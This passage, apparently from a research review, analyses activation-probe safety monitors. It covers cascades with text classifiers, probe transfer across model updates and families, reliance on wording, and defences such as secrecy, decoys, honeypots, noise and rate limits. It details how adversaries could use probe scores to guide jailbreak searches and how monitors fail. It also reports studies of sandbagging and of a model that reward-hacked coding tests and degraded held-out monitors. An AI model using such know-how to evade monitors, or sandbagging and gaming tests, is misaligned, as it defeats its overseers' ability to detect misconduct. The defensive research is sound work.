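Less overlap reduces false alarms in a cascade, because the system refuses a harmless request only when both monitors wrongly flag it. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, the system refuses only 0.25% of them. In Anthropic's 2025 study of monitors that need little computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe or another such monitor in front of their strongest classifier. This cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Some pairs did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone,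 which they attributed to uncorrelated errors. They warned that this improvement might not hold against attackers, who could find it easier to produce requests that the first stage reliably passes.

Designers can limit this weakness by making the first stage escalate very readily. If the first monitor missed only 0.5% of harmful requests and the second still missed 5%, a strict cascade with independent errors would miss about 5.5%, only slightly more than the second monitor alone. Anthropic's probe follows this approach, with 110 escalations for every refusal. But these miss rates are averages over a fixed collection of attacks, and a search that selects for the first monitor's mistakes would find attacks that it misses more often.

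In Anthropic's system, then, a probe score below the escalation threshold settles the monitor's decision, and a score above it settles only part. Even that part can be large. Suppose that, among escalated exchanges, the probe's and the classifier's scores vary by the same amount and are unrelated to each other. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the correlation between the probe's score and the final score is

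0.55 ÷ √(0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.77

If the two scores have a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to 0.85. Both values are well above 0.45, the break-even point in the screening example for a score requiring a tenth of the resources of a true evaluation. Even if the second monitor made completely different errors, the probe's score would therefore remain a good guide to the combined decision for anyone who could compute it. It would be a much weaker guide to whether the model answers and whether the answer is useful.

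### How different the errors are in practice

Neither company published how strongly the two stages' misses correlate in its production system, but both published indirect evidence that the stages make different errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared how monitors ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

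In Google's tests, the probe and the language model were better at catching different kinds of attack. Kramár and colleagues found that their rolling attention probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But the probe missed 42% of requests that another model had disguised, while Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed more of the attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, 26% compared with Flash's 14%.

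Anthropic suggests that the probe "appears to see things the external classifier can't". Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors did almost as well when the same model processed an altered transcript, which makes it doubtful that the probe needs the original activations to do this. Activations from the original run helped more when rewording the input changed the model's behaviour. The study did not test misuse monitors, but it leaves open the possibility that the probe and the external classifier disagree largely because they are different classifiers, not because one has information the other lacks.

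The two stages' errors are likely to overlap somewhat. Anthropic trained both stages on the same kind of synthetic data and, in its detailed experiments, trained the probe on scores from another text classifier. A mistake in that data or those scores could affect both stages.

### Attackers who adapt

Cunningham and colleagues cautioned in their 2025 study that nobody had attacked its monitors directly, and most later studies share this limitation. Guan and colleagues used only attacks that did not adapt to the monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam without the probe, so the attacking system received no feedback from the probe and could not adjust to it. If attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the response are counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour still had at least one attack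 that the probe missed. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Neither Anthropic's summary nor the paper reports an experiment that tests this claim separately, and Guan and colleagues cite research in which deliberately obscured activations defeated monitors of this kind.

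The campaign against Anthropic's production system was a fuller test than the others, because people attacked the complete system and could adjust to its responses. They had access to the defended model, sample questions and the grading criteria. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not mention access to the probe's scores or the model's activations. The single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts therefore measures how well the system resists people who see only its responses. An attacker with a graded score to follow could do better.

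## Whether a probe still works on another model

A probe's score can guide an adversary's search only while the probe works on the target model, and companies often update or replace their models. If a probe keeps working after such a change, the company does not have to label data or train and test a new one, but an adversary with a published or leaked copy can also use it for longer.

### From a base model to its successors

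A developer usually starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trains it further. Instruction tuning turns it into a chat assistant. Distillation trains it on reasoning written by a stronger model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models, then applied each probe unchanged to two models built from the same base: the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1.

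The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt that it had not seen in training. He also tested the probes on a second collection, OR-Bench, with 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The table gives each probe's AUROC on its base model and the change on each successor:

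| Base model | XSTest | Distilled | Chat | OR-Bench | Distilled | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 |

The largest loss was 0.015, and most of the changes were gains. XSTest is small, so a true loss of about 0.045 on one of the distilled models is still possible.

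The probes held up even though the successors' activations had moved considerably. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one, and found that distillation had turned it by 31 to 35 degrees and instruction tuning by 17 to 34. A turn of that size costs a linear probe surprisingly little. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their means lie d standard deviations apart, then

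AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turning the direction by an angle θ multiplies d by cos θ. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to d = 2.09, and after a turn of 30 degrees d is 1.81 and the AUROC is still 0.90.

The old probes did better on the distilled models than this formula predicts. They kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, while the angles alone imply 82% to 86%. Part of the movement was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's output, though four models is a small sample.

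### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

AUROC measures only ranking, but a monitor also needs a threshold that still behaves as it did when the operator set it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested ranking and thresholds separately. They trained linear probes on public models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced each model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 cases.

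The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases, fell by more than half in one and stayed between those limits in seven. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% on the Mistral-7B base model to 15.12% on its chat version. In the one case where false alarms fell by more than half, an update of that chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the monitor caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case, so by that measure the monitor still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, even in the 11 cases where the threshold failed.

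This happens because an update can move all the scores together. Suppose that harmless texts have scores with a mean of 0, harmful ones have a mean of 3, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33:

| Change in every score | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

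Real model updates shift a probe's scores and also stretch or compress them. In a test with predictions fixed in advance, Shire and Kim reproduced the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons when they modeled both the shift and the change in spread, and in 46 when they modeled the shift alone.

A company that checks only AUROC after an update will therefore miss most of these failures. Across many layers of the updated models, Shire and Kim found that a rule based on AUROC detected 2% of the damaged cases. Comparing the mean and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts detected 92% and correctly cleared 90% of the undamaged cases.

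Recalculating the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to within about 2% of the target rate and required no new labels. The company has to protect those prompts, because a few harmful ones among them can push the new threshold far too high.

Even with the threshold recalculated to restore the 1% rate, the worst Mistral update reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe caught in one dataset from 71% to 63%. AUROC barely reflected this loss, falling only from 0.970 to 0.967. The probe had become less reliable at ranking the highest-scoring texts, and a monitor with a strict threshold depends on that ranking.

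Other evidence on ranking is less favourable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested four kinds of probe on two models after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all updates, drops of that size were most common for probes that detect private information, at 57% of cases. The rate was 8% for probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them.

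The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* read activations from six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's 18 cases used the layer where each probe had worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. A carefully tuned probe therefore seems likely to keep its AUROC through an ordinary update, but a probe chosen at random may not.

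Probes retrained on the updated models regained most of the lost ranking performance, so the information was still present, but in a different direction. A mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, fitted without labels, repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it. Shire and Kim found that such a mapping often leaves the false-alarm rate off target, so a defender who repairs the ranking still has to reset the threshold.

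A monitor needs a working threshold, but a search depends mainly on the probe ranking candidates in the right order. A probe that its owner retired because the threshold failed can therefore still guide a search.

None of these studies tested whether the probe ranks near-identical variants in the same order on the new model, which matters more to a search than AUROC does. The studies also applied the old probe to the new model's activations, which an outsider can read only if the new model is open-weight. If the new model is closed, an outsider would have to rely on scores computed on the old model to predict the new monitor's scores for the same texts, and the AUROC in these studies does not measure how well that works.

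### Carrying a probe to an unrelated model

Two models trained from scratch by different companies have no common coordinates, so a probe's weights are meaningless if copied directly from one to the other. Researchers had earlier faced the same problem with image models. To test whether two networks held equivalent information, they "stitched" them together, joining the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other through a small trained layer.

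Relative representations avoid training a connection between models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) run the same few hundred reference texts, called anchors, through both models. They describe every new text by the angles between its activation and the anchors' activations. A probe trained on these angles can read any model that has processed the same anchors.

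In the earlier example of swapped coordinates, one model represents a text as (3, 0) and the other as (0, 3). Suppose the first model represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second represents them as (0, 1) and (1, 0). In both models, the text is at 0 degrees from the first anchor and 90 degrees from the second, so a probe that reads these angles gives the text the same score in each model.

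The method is exact only if one model's activations are a rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled copy of the other's. If a model stretches some directions more than others, the angles change. Bakker and Louizos tested whether independently trained models are similar enough, using six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They joined the activations from all of a model's layers before measuring the angles, so they did not have to match layers between models.

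For safety monitoring, the probe predicted whether a separate classifier would judge the model's answer unsafe. On one dataset, AUROC was 0.949 on the probe's own model and 0.864 after transfer to another. On a second dataset, it was 0.875 and 0.836. On average, the transferred probes kept 85% of their original AUROC margin above 0.5, the level of guessing. Ordinary probes transferred between two models with activations of the same length did no better than chance. Transfer reduced performance more when false alarms had to be rare.

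Results were less dependable on models from outside the original group. On the second dataset, AUROC was 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B but 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. A transferred probe that predicted whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct fell to 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the model's activations contained information that the transferred probe did not detect.

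Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, compared relative representations with a simpler method on 30 pairs drawn from six models. For the simpler method, they ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models of a pair and calculated the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. Applying that rotation to the probe's weights gives weights for the second model. The typical AUROC was 0.11 to 0.19 higher than with relative representations, depending on the kind of probe. On XSTest, at a 5% false-alarm rate, a rotated probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with at most 41% for a probe that used relative representations and 86% for one trained on the second model.

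Mappings more flexible than a rotation matched the ordinary sentences more closely, but the probe transferred worse through them, even with 20,000 sentences. Alpman and Altun attribute this to directions that vary little in ordinary text but help to separate the probe's two classes. A mapping that minimises its error on ordinary text shrinks these directions, while a rotation does not change their length.

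Probes transferred best when the label described the input rather than the model's behavior. When the label was whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one kind of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. Part of that loss was unavoidable because the models behave differently on the same prompts. An adversary also wants a useful answer from a particular model, and a transferred probe is likely to be more informative about whether a request looks harmful than about whether that model will help.

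A third method, from Lee and Kondor, aligns only the directions that a collection of probes can detect. When they moved probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model, the AUROC was 0.93 for toxicity but 0.67 for jailbreaks, down from 0.97 for the original jailbreak probe. Probes can therefore transfer between model families, but a defender has to test each probe on each new model before relying on it.

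### How much of the score comes from the wording

Probes might transfer so well because they partly detect patterns in the text, which is identical for every model. This suspicion draws on a critique by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences was usually above 95%.

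Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt but kept the prompt's form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same harmless requests, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of malicious prompts in the training data.

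They also did badly on unfamiliar datasets, where one probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 29%. That test set contained only harmful prompts, so a shifted threshold could account for some of the fall, but not all of it. Another probe flagged 5.4% of prompts in a harmless dataset and only 0.5% in a harmful one, so its ranking of prompts had failed too, at least near the threshold.

These experiments are most informative about probes trained on data whose labels can be predicted from wording alone. That is harder on XSTest, where Tsatsos found a clear advantage for probes. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, which was 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes. On OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes on the base models also responded partly to the appearance of harm, flagging 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench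 requests that sound harmful but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

Alpman and Altun found that transferred probes had a larger advantage over text classifiers when the wording of prompts changed. On one set of harmful requests, the transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.95, while two text classifiers each had 0.76. On 100 harmless prompts containing suspicious words, the text classifiers raised false alarms on 22% and 43%, and the transferred probe raised none. But those prompts were synthetic, and the text classifiers were small. On prompts like those in the training data, text classifiers did about as well as probes.

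Probes that look for a model's own misconduct also depend on text that reveals it, such as an instruction to misbehave or reasoning in which the model mentions what it is doing. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, examined probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. When the researchers removed such passages, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. They also trained models to misbehave without mentioning it. On these models, the bias probe had an AUROC of 0.58 instead of 0.74, and the sandbagging probe had 0.51, close to guessing, instead of 0.89.

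Another ICML paper, *The Illusion of Intent*, reports that removing the most predictive words reduced the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful information would score about 0.5. A score near 0 means that the probe ranked most pairs of malicious and benign prompts in the wrong order, so the edited prompts still contained a strong cue that misled it. The layout of a prompt can be such a cue. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmark questions.

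Dependence on wording is a more serious fault in a sandbagging probe than in a misuse probe. A sandbagging probe is supposed to detect behaviour that is hidden in the text, so it has little value if it works only when the text reveals that behaviour. A misuse probe classifies requests, and their wording is legitimate evidence of misuse. Relying on wording becomes a weakness when harmless requests use the same words as harmful ones, or when harmful requests avoid those words.

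### What secrecy protects

If a probe's score depends mostly on a prompt's wording, an outsider could get similar scores from a text classifier trained on labelled prompts, without access to the probe or the model's activations. This would work for closed models as well as open ones.

The screening formula can be used to estimate roughly how much keeping a probe secret reduces a searcher's gain. Suppose the secret probe's score has a correlation of 0.7 with what the searcher wants, and a text classifier's score has a correlation of 0.8 with the probe's. If the classifier is related to the searcher's aim only through what it shares with the probe, its correlation with that aim is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Choosing the best of ten candidates then gains 1.08 standard deviations with the probe and 0.86 with the classifier, so secrecy removes only a fifth of the gain. If the classifier's correlation with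 the probe were 0.3, its gain would be 0.32 standard deviations, and secrecy would remove 70%.

Neither correlation is known for a deployed probe, but comparisons with text classifiers suggest which case applies. Secrecy probably protects little on familiar kinds of prompt, where text classifiers rank about as well as probes. The comparison by Guan and colleagues supports this, since a monitor given only text had a slightly higher AUROC than their best probe. Secrecy protects more where the probe clearly outperforms text classifiers, as on XSTest, so the probes most worth keeping secret are also the ones that add most as monitors.

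Two classifiers with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes. A text classifier can learn roughly what looks harmful without revealing which harmful requests a particular probe misses. Anthropic found that its probe and a text classifier agreed less on how to rank jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers did. Someone with the probe itself could find its individual errors, but someone with a home-made substitute would find many of them only by luck.

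An outsider can also train a new probe on an open-weight model, and this may take very little data. Alpman and Altun calculated that, to match a transferred probe, a new one would need four or fewer labelled examples from the second model on XSTest and 57 on the hardest of their four tasks. Company probes trained on tens of thousands of prompts, or on a million labels, would be harder to match. Transferring a simple probe, though, has little benefit for a defender who still has labelled data, or for an adversary who steals the probe but already has a few dozen labelled examples.

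## Ways to make a probe less useful as a guide

Keeping a probe secret protects it only partly, since an outsider can often train a substitute. Defenders have therefore also tried to make the score itself a worse guide. A defence can make the score correlate less with what the searcher wants, make it harder to check whether a candidate really works, or make the searcher's findings go out of date sooner. All of these have drawbacks, usually missed attacks, extra computation or trouble for ordinary users.

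### Decoys in image classifiers

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, planted false optima in image classifiers to catch adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier choose the wrong label. Attackers usually find such changes with an optimisation that follows the classifier's output. Shan and colleagues trained the classifier to associate each label with a faint pattern, called a trapdoor, so that adding the pattern to almost any image made the classifier choose that label. Because trapdoors were an easy shortcut, attackers' searches tended to converge on them instead of on the classifier's natural weaknesses. The defender recorded the typical activations that each trapdoor produced and flagged any image with similar activations.

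A trapdoor resembles the dent at x = 3 in the earlier example, except that the defender knows where it is. An attacker who tried the altered image on the classifier would get the wrong label and conclude that the attack had worked. But the attacker also wanted the wrong label to go unnoticed, and only the detector could show whether it would. Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no copy of the detector. The defence therefore lowered the correlation between the classifier's output and the attacker's aim, and also left the attacker unable to check whether the attack would be noticed.

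When every label had a trapdoor, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples from six attack methods on four datasets at a 5% false-alarm rate, and at least 88% at a 2% rate. The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell by at most 1.04%, and training took up to 50% longer. Those false-alarm rates would be far too high for a chat service, since Anthropic's two-stage system refuses only about 0.05% of its traffic.

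After a conference accepted the paper, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence. He developed two attacks that found and avoided the trapdoors, using much more computation than the original tests. Shan and colleagues reported in their final version that these attacks broke the basic design. Preliminary results suggested that several trapdoors per label and random changes to the detector might help. The 94% figure therefore applies to attackers who did not tailor their search to the trapdoors.

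### Decoys in language models

An automated search against a chat service needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether an answer succeeds. Several recent decoys target this judge. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ProAct. When the protected model refuses a request, ProAct replaces the refusal with a harmless reply that looks like a successful answer. If the judge accepts the reply, the search stops early. ProAct therefore lowers the correlation between the judge's verdict and real success.

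Zhao and colleagues ran four automated attacks on six models with four sets of harmful requests, which makes 96 combinations. The attack success rate was below 5% in 48 combinations with ProAct and in 18 without it. ProAct was less effective against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. On one set of requests, it lowered the success rate of such an attack against Llama-3-8B only from 79% to 69%.

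ProAct added about 374 input tokens and 3 output tokens to each harmless request, and it did not change two models' scores on a test of following instructions. The main harm to users would come when a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, because the user would get a misleading reply instead of an honest refusal. The instruction-following test could hardly reveal this harm, since it gives a model little reason to refuse. None of the tests involved a searcher who knew about the decoys, and many of the decoys would not fool a careful reader. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a related system that also delays its misleading replies, so each attempt takes the attacker more time.

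A developer can also train the model itself to fail in a less useful way. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, wrote "honeypot" answers that stay on the subject of a harmful request but contain nothing a person could use. Their training penalises both real harmful answers and honeypots, but it treats honeypots as the lesser failure. They first checked how well different judges could tell the two kinds of answer apart:

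| Judge | Real harmful answers | Honeypot answers |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96% flagged | 91% flagged |
| JailJudge | 92% flagged | 93% flagged |
| StrongREJECT | 94% flagged | 84% flagged |
| WildGuard | 92% flagged | 95% flagged |
| Stronger model told to look for usable detail | 78% flagged | 36% flagged |
| People rating usefulness from 0 to 4 | 3.38 | 1.50 |

Suppose a searcher has equal numbers of honeypots and real answers, and keeps every answer that a judge flags. With the HarmBench judge, 49% of the answers kept would be honeypots, compared with 32% with the stronger model. The honeypots mostly fool judges that require little computation, so they push a searcher towards slower models or human review.

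Simko and colleagues then added honeypot training to two existing defences and attacked the combined defences. The attacks' average success rate across judges fell in seven of eight comparisons, by between 5 and 21 percentage points. In the eighth, an attacking model that learned from a judge's scores did better against the honeypot version, succeeding 55% of the time instead of 47%. For one model, human ratings of the answers that attacks produced fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with one defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with the other. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by at most about 1.5 points. The training did not consistently help against an attacker who already had a large collection of useful harmful answers to optimise towards, because such an attacker does not depend on a judge that decoys can mislead.

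Decoys inside an open-weight model have to work even after someone alters the model. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, trained models to behave normally until someone removes their refusals, and then to give fluent answers that contain a serious error. Seven of the eight models met success criteria set in advance. With their refusals removed, between 51% and 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained what a judge considered a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence.

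Nothing in an answer marks the error, so the searcher has to check every important detail. On one model, comparing 64 answers per request recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests, while a checker able to verify every detail would have found a fully correct one for 41.7%. The gap gives an idea of how much the protection depends on details being hard to check. The defence fails if a clean copy of the model is public. A wrong instruction in a hazardous field could also hurt someone, and Russinovich says that safe use would need better control over the false answers.

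### Signals that are hidden or distorted

The standard warning about hiding a signal also comes from research on image classifiers. Many attacks on these classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image affects the output most. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them seemed strong because their gradients were missing, random or misleading. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and the other one partially, under the conditions each defence's designers had set. The defences had made errors harder to find with the usual tools but had not removed them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it nontrivial to establish by testing whether a defence has removed errors or only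 made them harder to find.

A defender should be suspicious if an attacker with full access to a classifier does worse than one without it, or if a directed search does no better than random guessing. In either case, the directed search is probably failing for technical reasons, and a better one might succeed. But a defence can hide its gradient without producing any of the known warning signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) therefore warn against treating a checklist of these signs as a conclusive test.

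In a recent parallel from language models, *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) added a strong false signal to the activations of open-weight models to mislead people who try to locate and remove the model's refusals. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the standard attack's success rate fell from 85% to 1.8%, but it reached 65% when the attacker adapted to the defence, so testing only the standard attack would greatly overestimate the protection. The method is still attractive because each optimisation run takes about two minutes on one chip, and the best of the more demanding defences did only slightly better against the adaptive attack, at 58%.

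Hiding a probe's gradient is even less effective against an evolutionary search, which uses only the ranking of candidates by probe score. The defender would have to disturb that ranking. Adding random noise does this, but it also makes detection less reliable.

Take the probe from the earlier threshold example, with average scores of 0 for harmless texts and 3 for harmful ones and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Suppose that, among harmful texts, its score has a correlation of 0.7 with what a searcher wants. The defender now adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score and resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%:

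| Version of the score | Harmful texts caught | Correlation with the searcher's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 0.70 |
| With noise | 42% | 0.49 |
| With noise, averaged over nine readings | Not applicable | 0.66 |

When noise is added to the probe's readings, the defender loses almost half of the detections on live traffic, where each request gets one reading. A searcher who can average nine readings of the same text recovers most of the guidance. Using the same noise every time a text is read would prevent this averaging, but the probe would then repeat the same additional mistakes on that text.

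A better arrangement is to use the original score for flagging and never show it to anyone outside the company. Adding noise to a displayed score then doesn't reduce detection accuracy, though the company might as well display no score at all. Neither option affects someone who has the probe and the model, since they can calculate the original score themselves.

### Probes that make different mistakes

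An error that a searcher finds in one probe helps against another probe only if both make it. Suppose that a search against probe A, which behaves like the original probe in the last example, finds a harmful text that scores 0 instead of the usual 3. Probe B has the same average, spread and threshold. How likely B is to flag the text depends on how strongly the two probes' scores correlate among harmful texts:

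| Correlation between A and B | Expected score on B | Chance that B flags the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Almost 0 |

A second probe loses most of its benefit if its errors are even moderately correlated with the first's, because the search has selected a text on which the first probe's error is extreme. Anthropic and Google get some variety by pairing a probe with a language model. A defender using only probes could train several and choose one at random for each request. Any single reading would then be a weaker predictor of the decision on the next request, and a text that passed once might not pass again.

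Choosing a probe at random makes detection much worse, though. If four probes have a correlation of 0.3 with one another within each class, the average of their scores catches 98% of harmful texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one probe chosen at random catches 75%. The searcher can still estimate the average score by submitting the same text repeatedly. Averaging the probes and keeping the result private is therefore usually better than choosing among them, unless repeated readings are difficult to get.

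Scheduled retraining can shorten the time a searcher's findings stay valid. Suppose finding a weakness takes 30 days. If the defender replaces the probe every 90 days, the searcher has 60 days to use the weakness. If the defender replaces it every 30 days, the searcher has no time to use it. This assumes the new probe doesn't have the same weakness, but it often does.

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, has a single best set of weights for given data when it includes a standard penalty on large weights. Refitting it on the same data and the same model's activations will produce practically the same probe, whatever the random starting point. More complex probes can end up with different weights, but they learn from the same labels and are likely to repeat many of the same mistakes.

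Training probes on different data makes them more varied. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten linear probes on separate sets of 500 examples each. The average cosine similarity between their weights was 0.25, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Wehner and Fritz concluded that the probes were less likely to share failures. But chance has a large effect on the weights when there are only 500 examples, and two probes trained on half a million examples each would probably be much more alike.

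Different weights also do not guarantee different scores. Suppose two of the numbers in an activation are always equal. A probe with weights (1, 0) uses the first and a probe with weights (0, 1) uses the second. The weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but the probes give every text the same score, so they make the same mistakes.

A defender should therefore compare the probes' mistakes directly. One way is to collect harmful texts that the old probe missed, set both probes to the same false-alarm rate, and calculate

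carry-over = texts that both probes miss ÷ texts that the old probe misses

If the new probe misses 90 of 100 texts that got past the old one, retraining has invalidated only a tenth of the collection. The texts should come from an authorised search against the old probe, not only from an ordinary test set, because a search finds more extreme errors. At a correlation of 0.3 in the table above, a harmful text that probe A scores at 0 has a 59% chance of also getting past probe B, compared with 25% for an average harmful text. Each replacement also requires new tests and a new threshold, so frequent retraining makes sense only if few of the old texts get past the new probe.

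### Less feedback and fewer attempts

A defender who runs a closed service can limit what each attempt reveals by returning only a decision to allow or block, not the probe's score. A score with two decimal places can take about 100 values and conveys at most 6.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The decision conveys at most one bit, and averages only 0.08 bits if the service allows 99% of the searcher's requests. The searcher can learn more per request by submitting requests close to the threshold, but the service will then block many more of them.

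Even plain refusals can guide a search. Zhao and colleagues studied an automated attack that rewrites its request after each reply, and recorded when the successful attacks got past an input filter:

| Attempt | Share of all successes | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 14% | 26% |
| 3 | 10% | 36% |
| 4 | 44% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% |

The table shows only successful attacks, not how many failed. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the first would have produced more successes than any later one. The peak at the fourth attempt suggests that the attack made use of earlier replies, though it does not separate the effect of the refusals from other improvements. A limit of three attempts would have stopped 64% of these attacks. It would also stop people who reword a harmless request because the model misunderstood it.

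Limiting the number of attempts helps much more when the searcher needs one rare success than when the searcher wants the best of many candidates. The screening formula implies that cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 100 lowers the gain from choosing the best one by only 23%. But if each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the same cut lowers the chance of at least one success from about 10% to about 1%.

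Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the system with a probe. At that rate, someone limited to 100 attempts a day would need over five years. A group with 200 accounts would need about ten days, so a limit per account would do little to slow an attacker unless the company can also recognise accounts used by the same group.

Repeated attempts also give the company evidence, so a monitor that misses most individual attempts can still detect the search. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and the company reviews any account with at least five flags. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests has about a 0.4% chance of being reviewed. An adversary whose requests are flagged 20% of the time has a 98% chance of being reviewed within 50 requests.

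The calculation assumes that flags on harmless requests are independent, which is optimistic. A toxicologist or a security engineer may trigger many flags in an ordinary day's work. Even 0.4% of a million heavy users is 4,000 people. Counting only flags on closely related requests would reduce accidental reviews, but the company would have to store and compare more of its users' conversations. A person should review an account before the company closes it.

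These measures make it harder to check results against the real probe only when the adversary searches through the company's service. An adversary who searches on an open-weight model and submits only the final result leaves the company very little to notice.

### Monitors kept out of training

A held-out monitor is an independent check because the developer keeps it out of training, publication and routine feedback. If a model learns in training to satisfy the ordinary monitors without behaving better, the held-out monitor should still reveal the problem. This works only if training against one monitor does not make the others less effective, and experiments in 2026 found that it sometimes does.

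The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on programming problems where it could cheat by writing code that passed only the visible test. In each run, they lowered the model's reward when one monitor rated its work as suspicious, and they held several others out of training. The monitors included two linear probes and two language models, a weaker one with an AUROC of about 0.9 and a stronger one with about 0.99.

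Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors worse at separating cheating from honest work. Training against the weaker language-model monitor tended to make the probes worse, while training against the stronger one improved most of the other monitors. The experiments covered one model and one kind of task, and many of the estimates were imprecise, so the direction of these effects could differ with other models or tasks.

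A held-out monitor, like a probe after a model update, may need only a new threshold, or it may also have become worse at ranking. In one run against the weaker language model, the AUROC of a held-out monitor based on the stronger model fell from 0.996 to 0.81. The trained model had started stating hundreds of times that its code was perfect. It did this with honest solutions too, so the monitor scored those as more suspicious as well.

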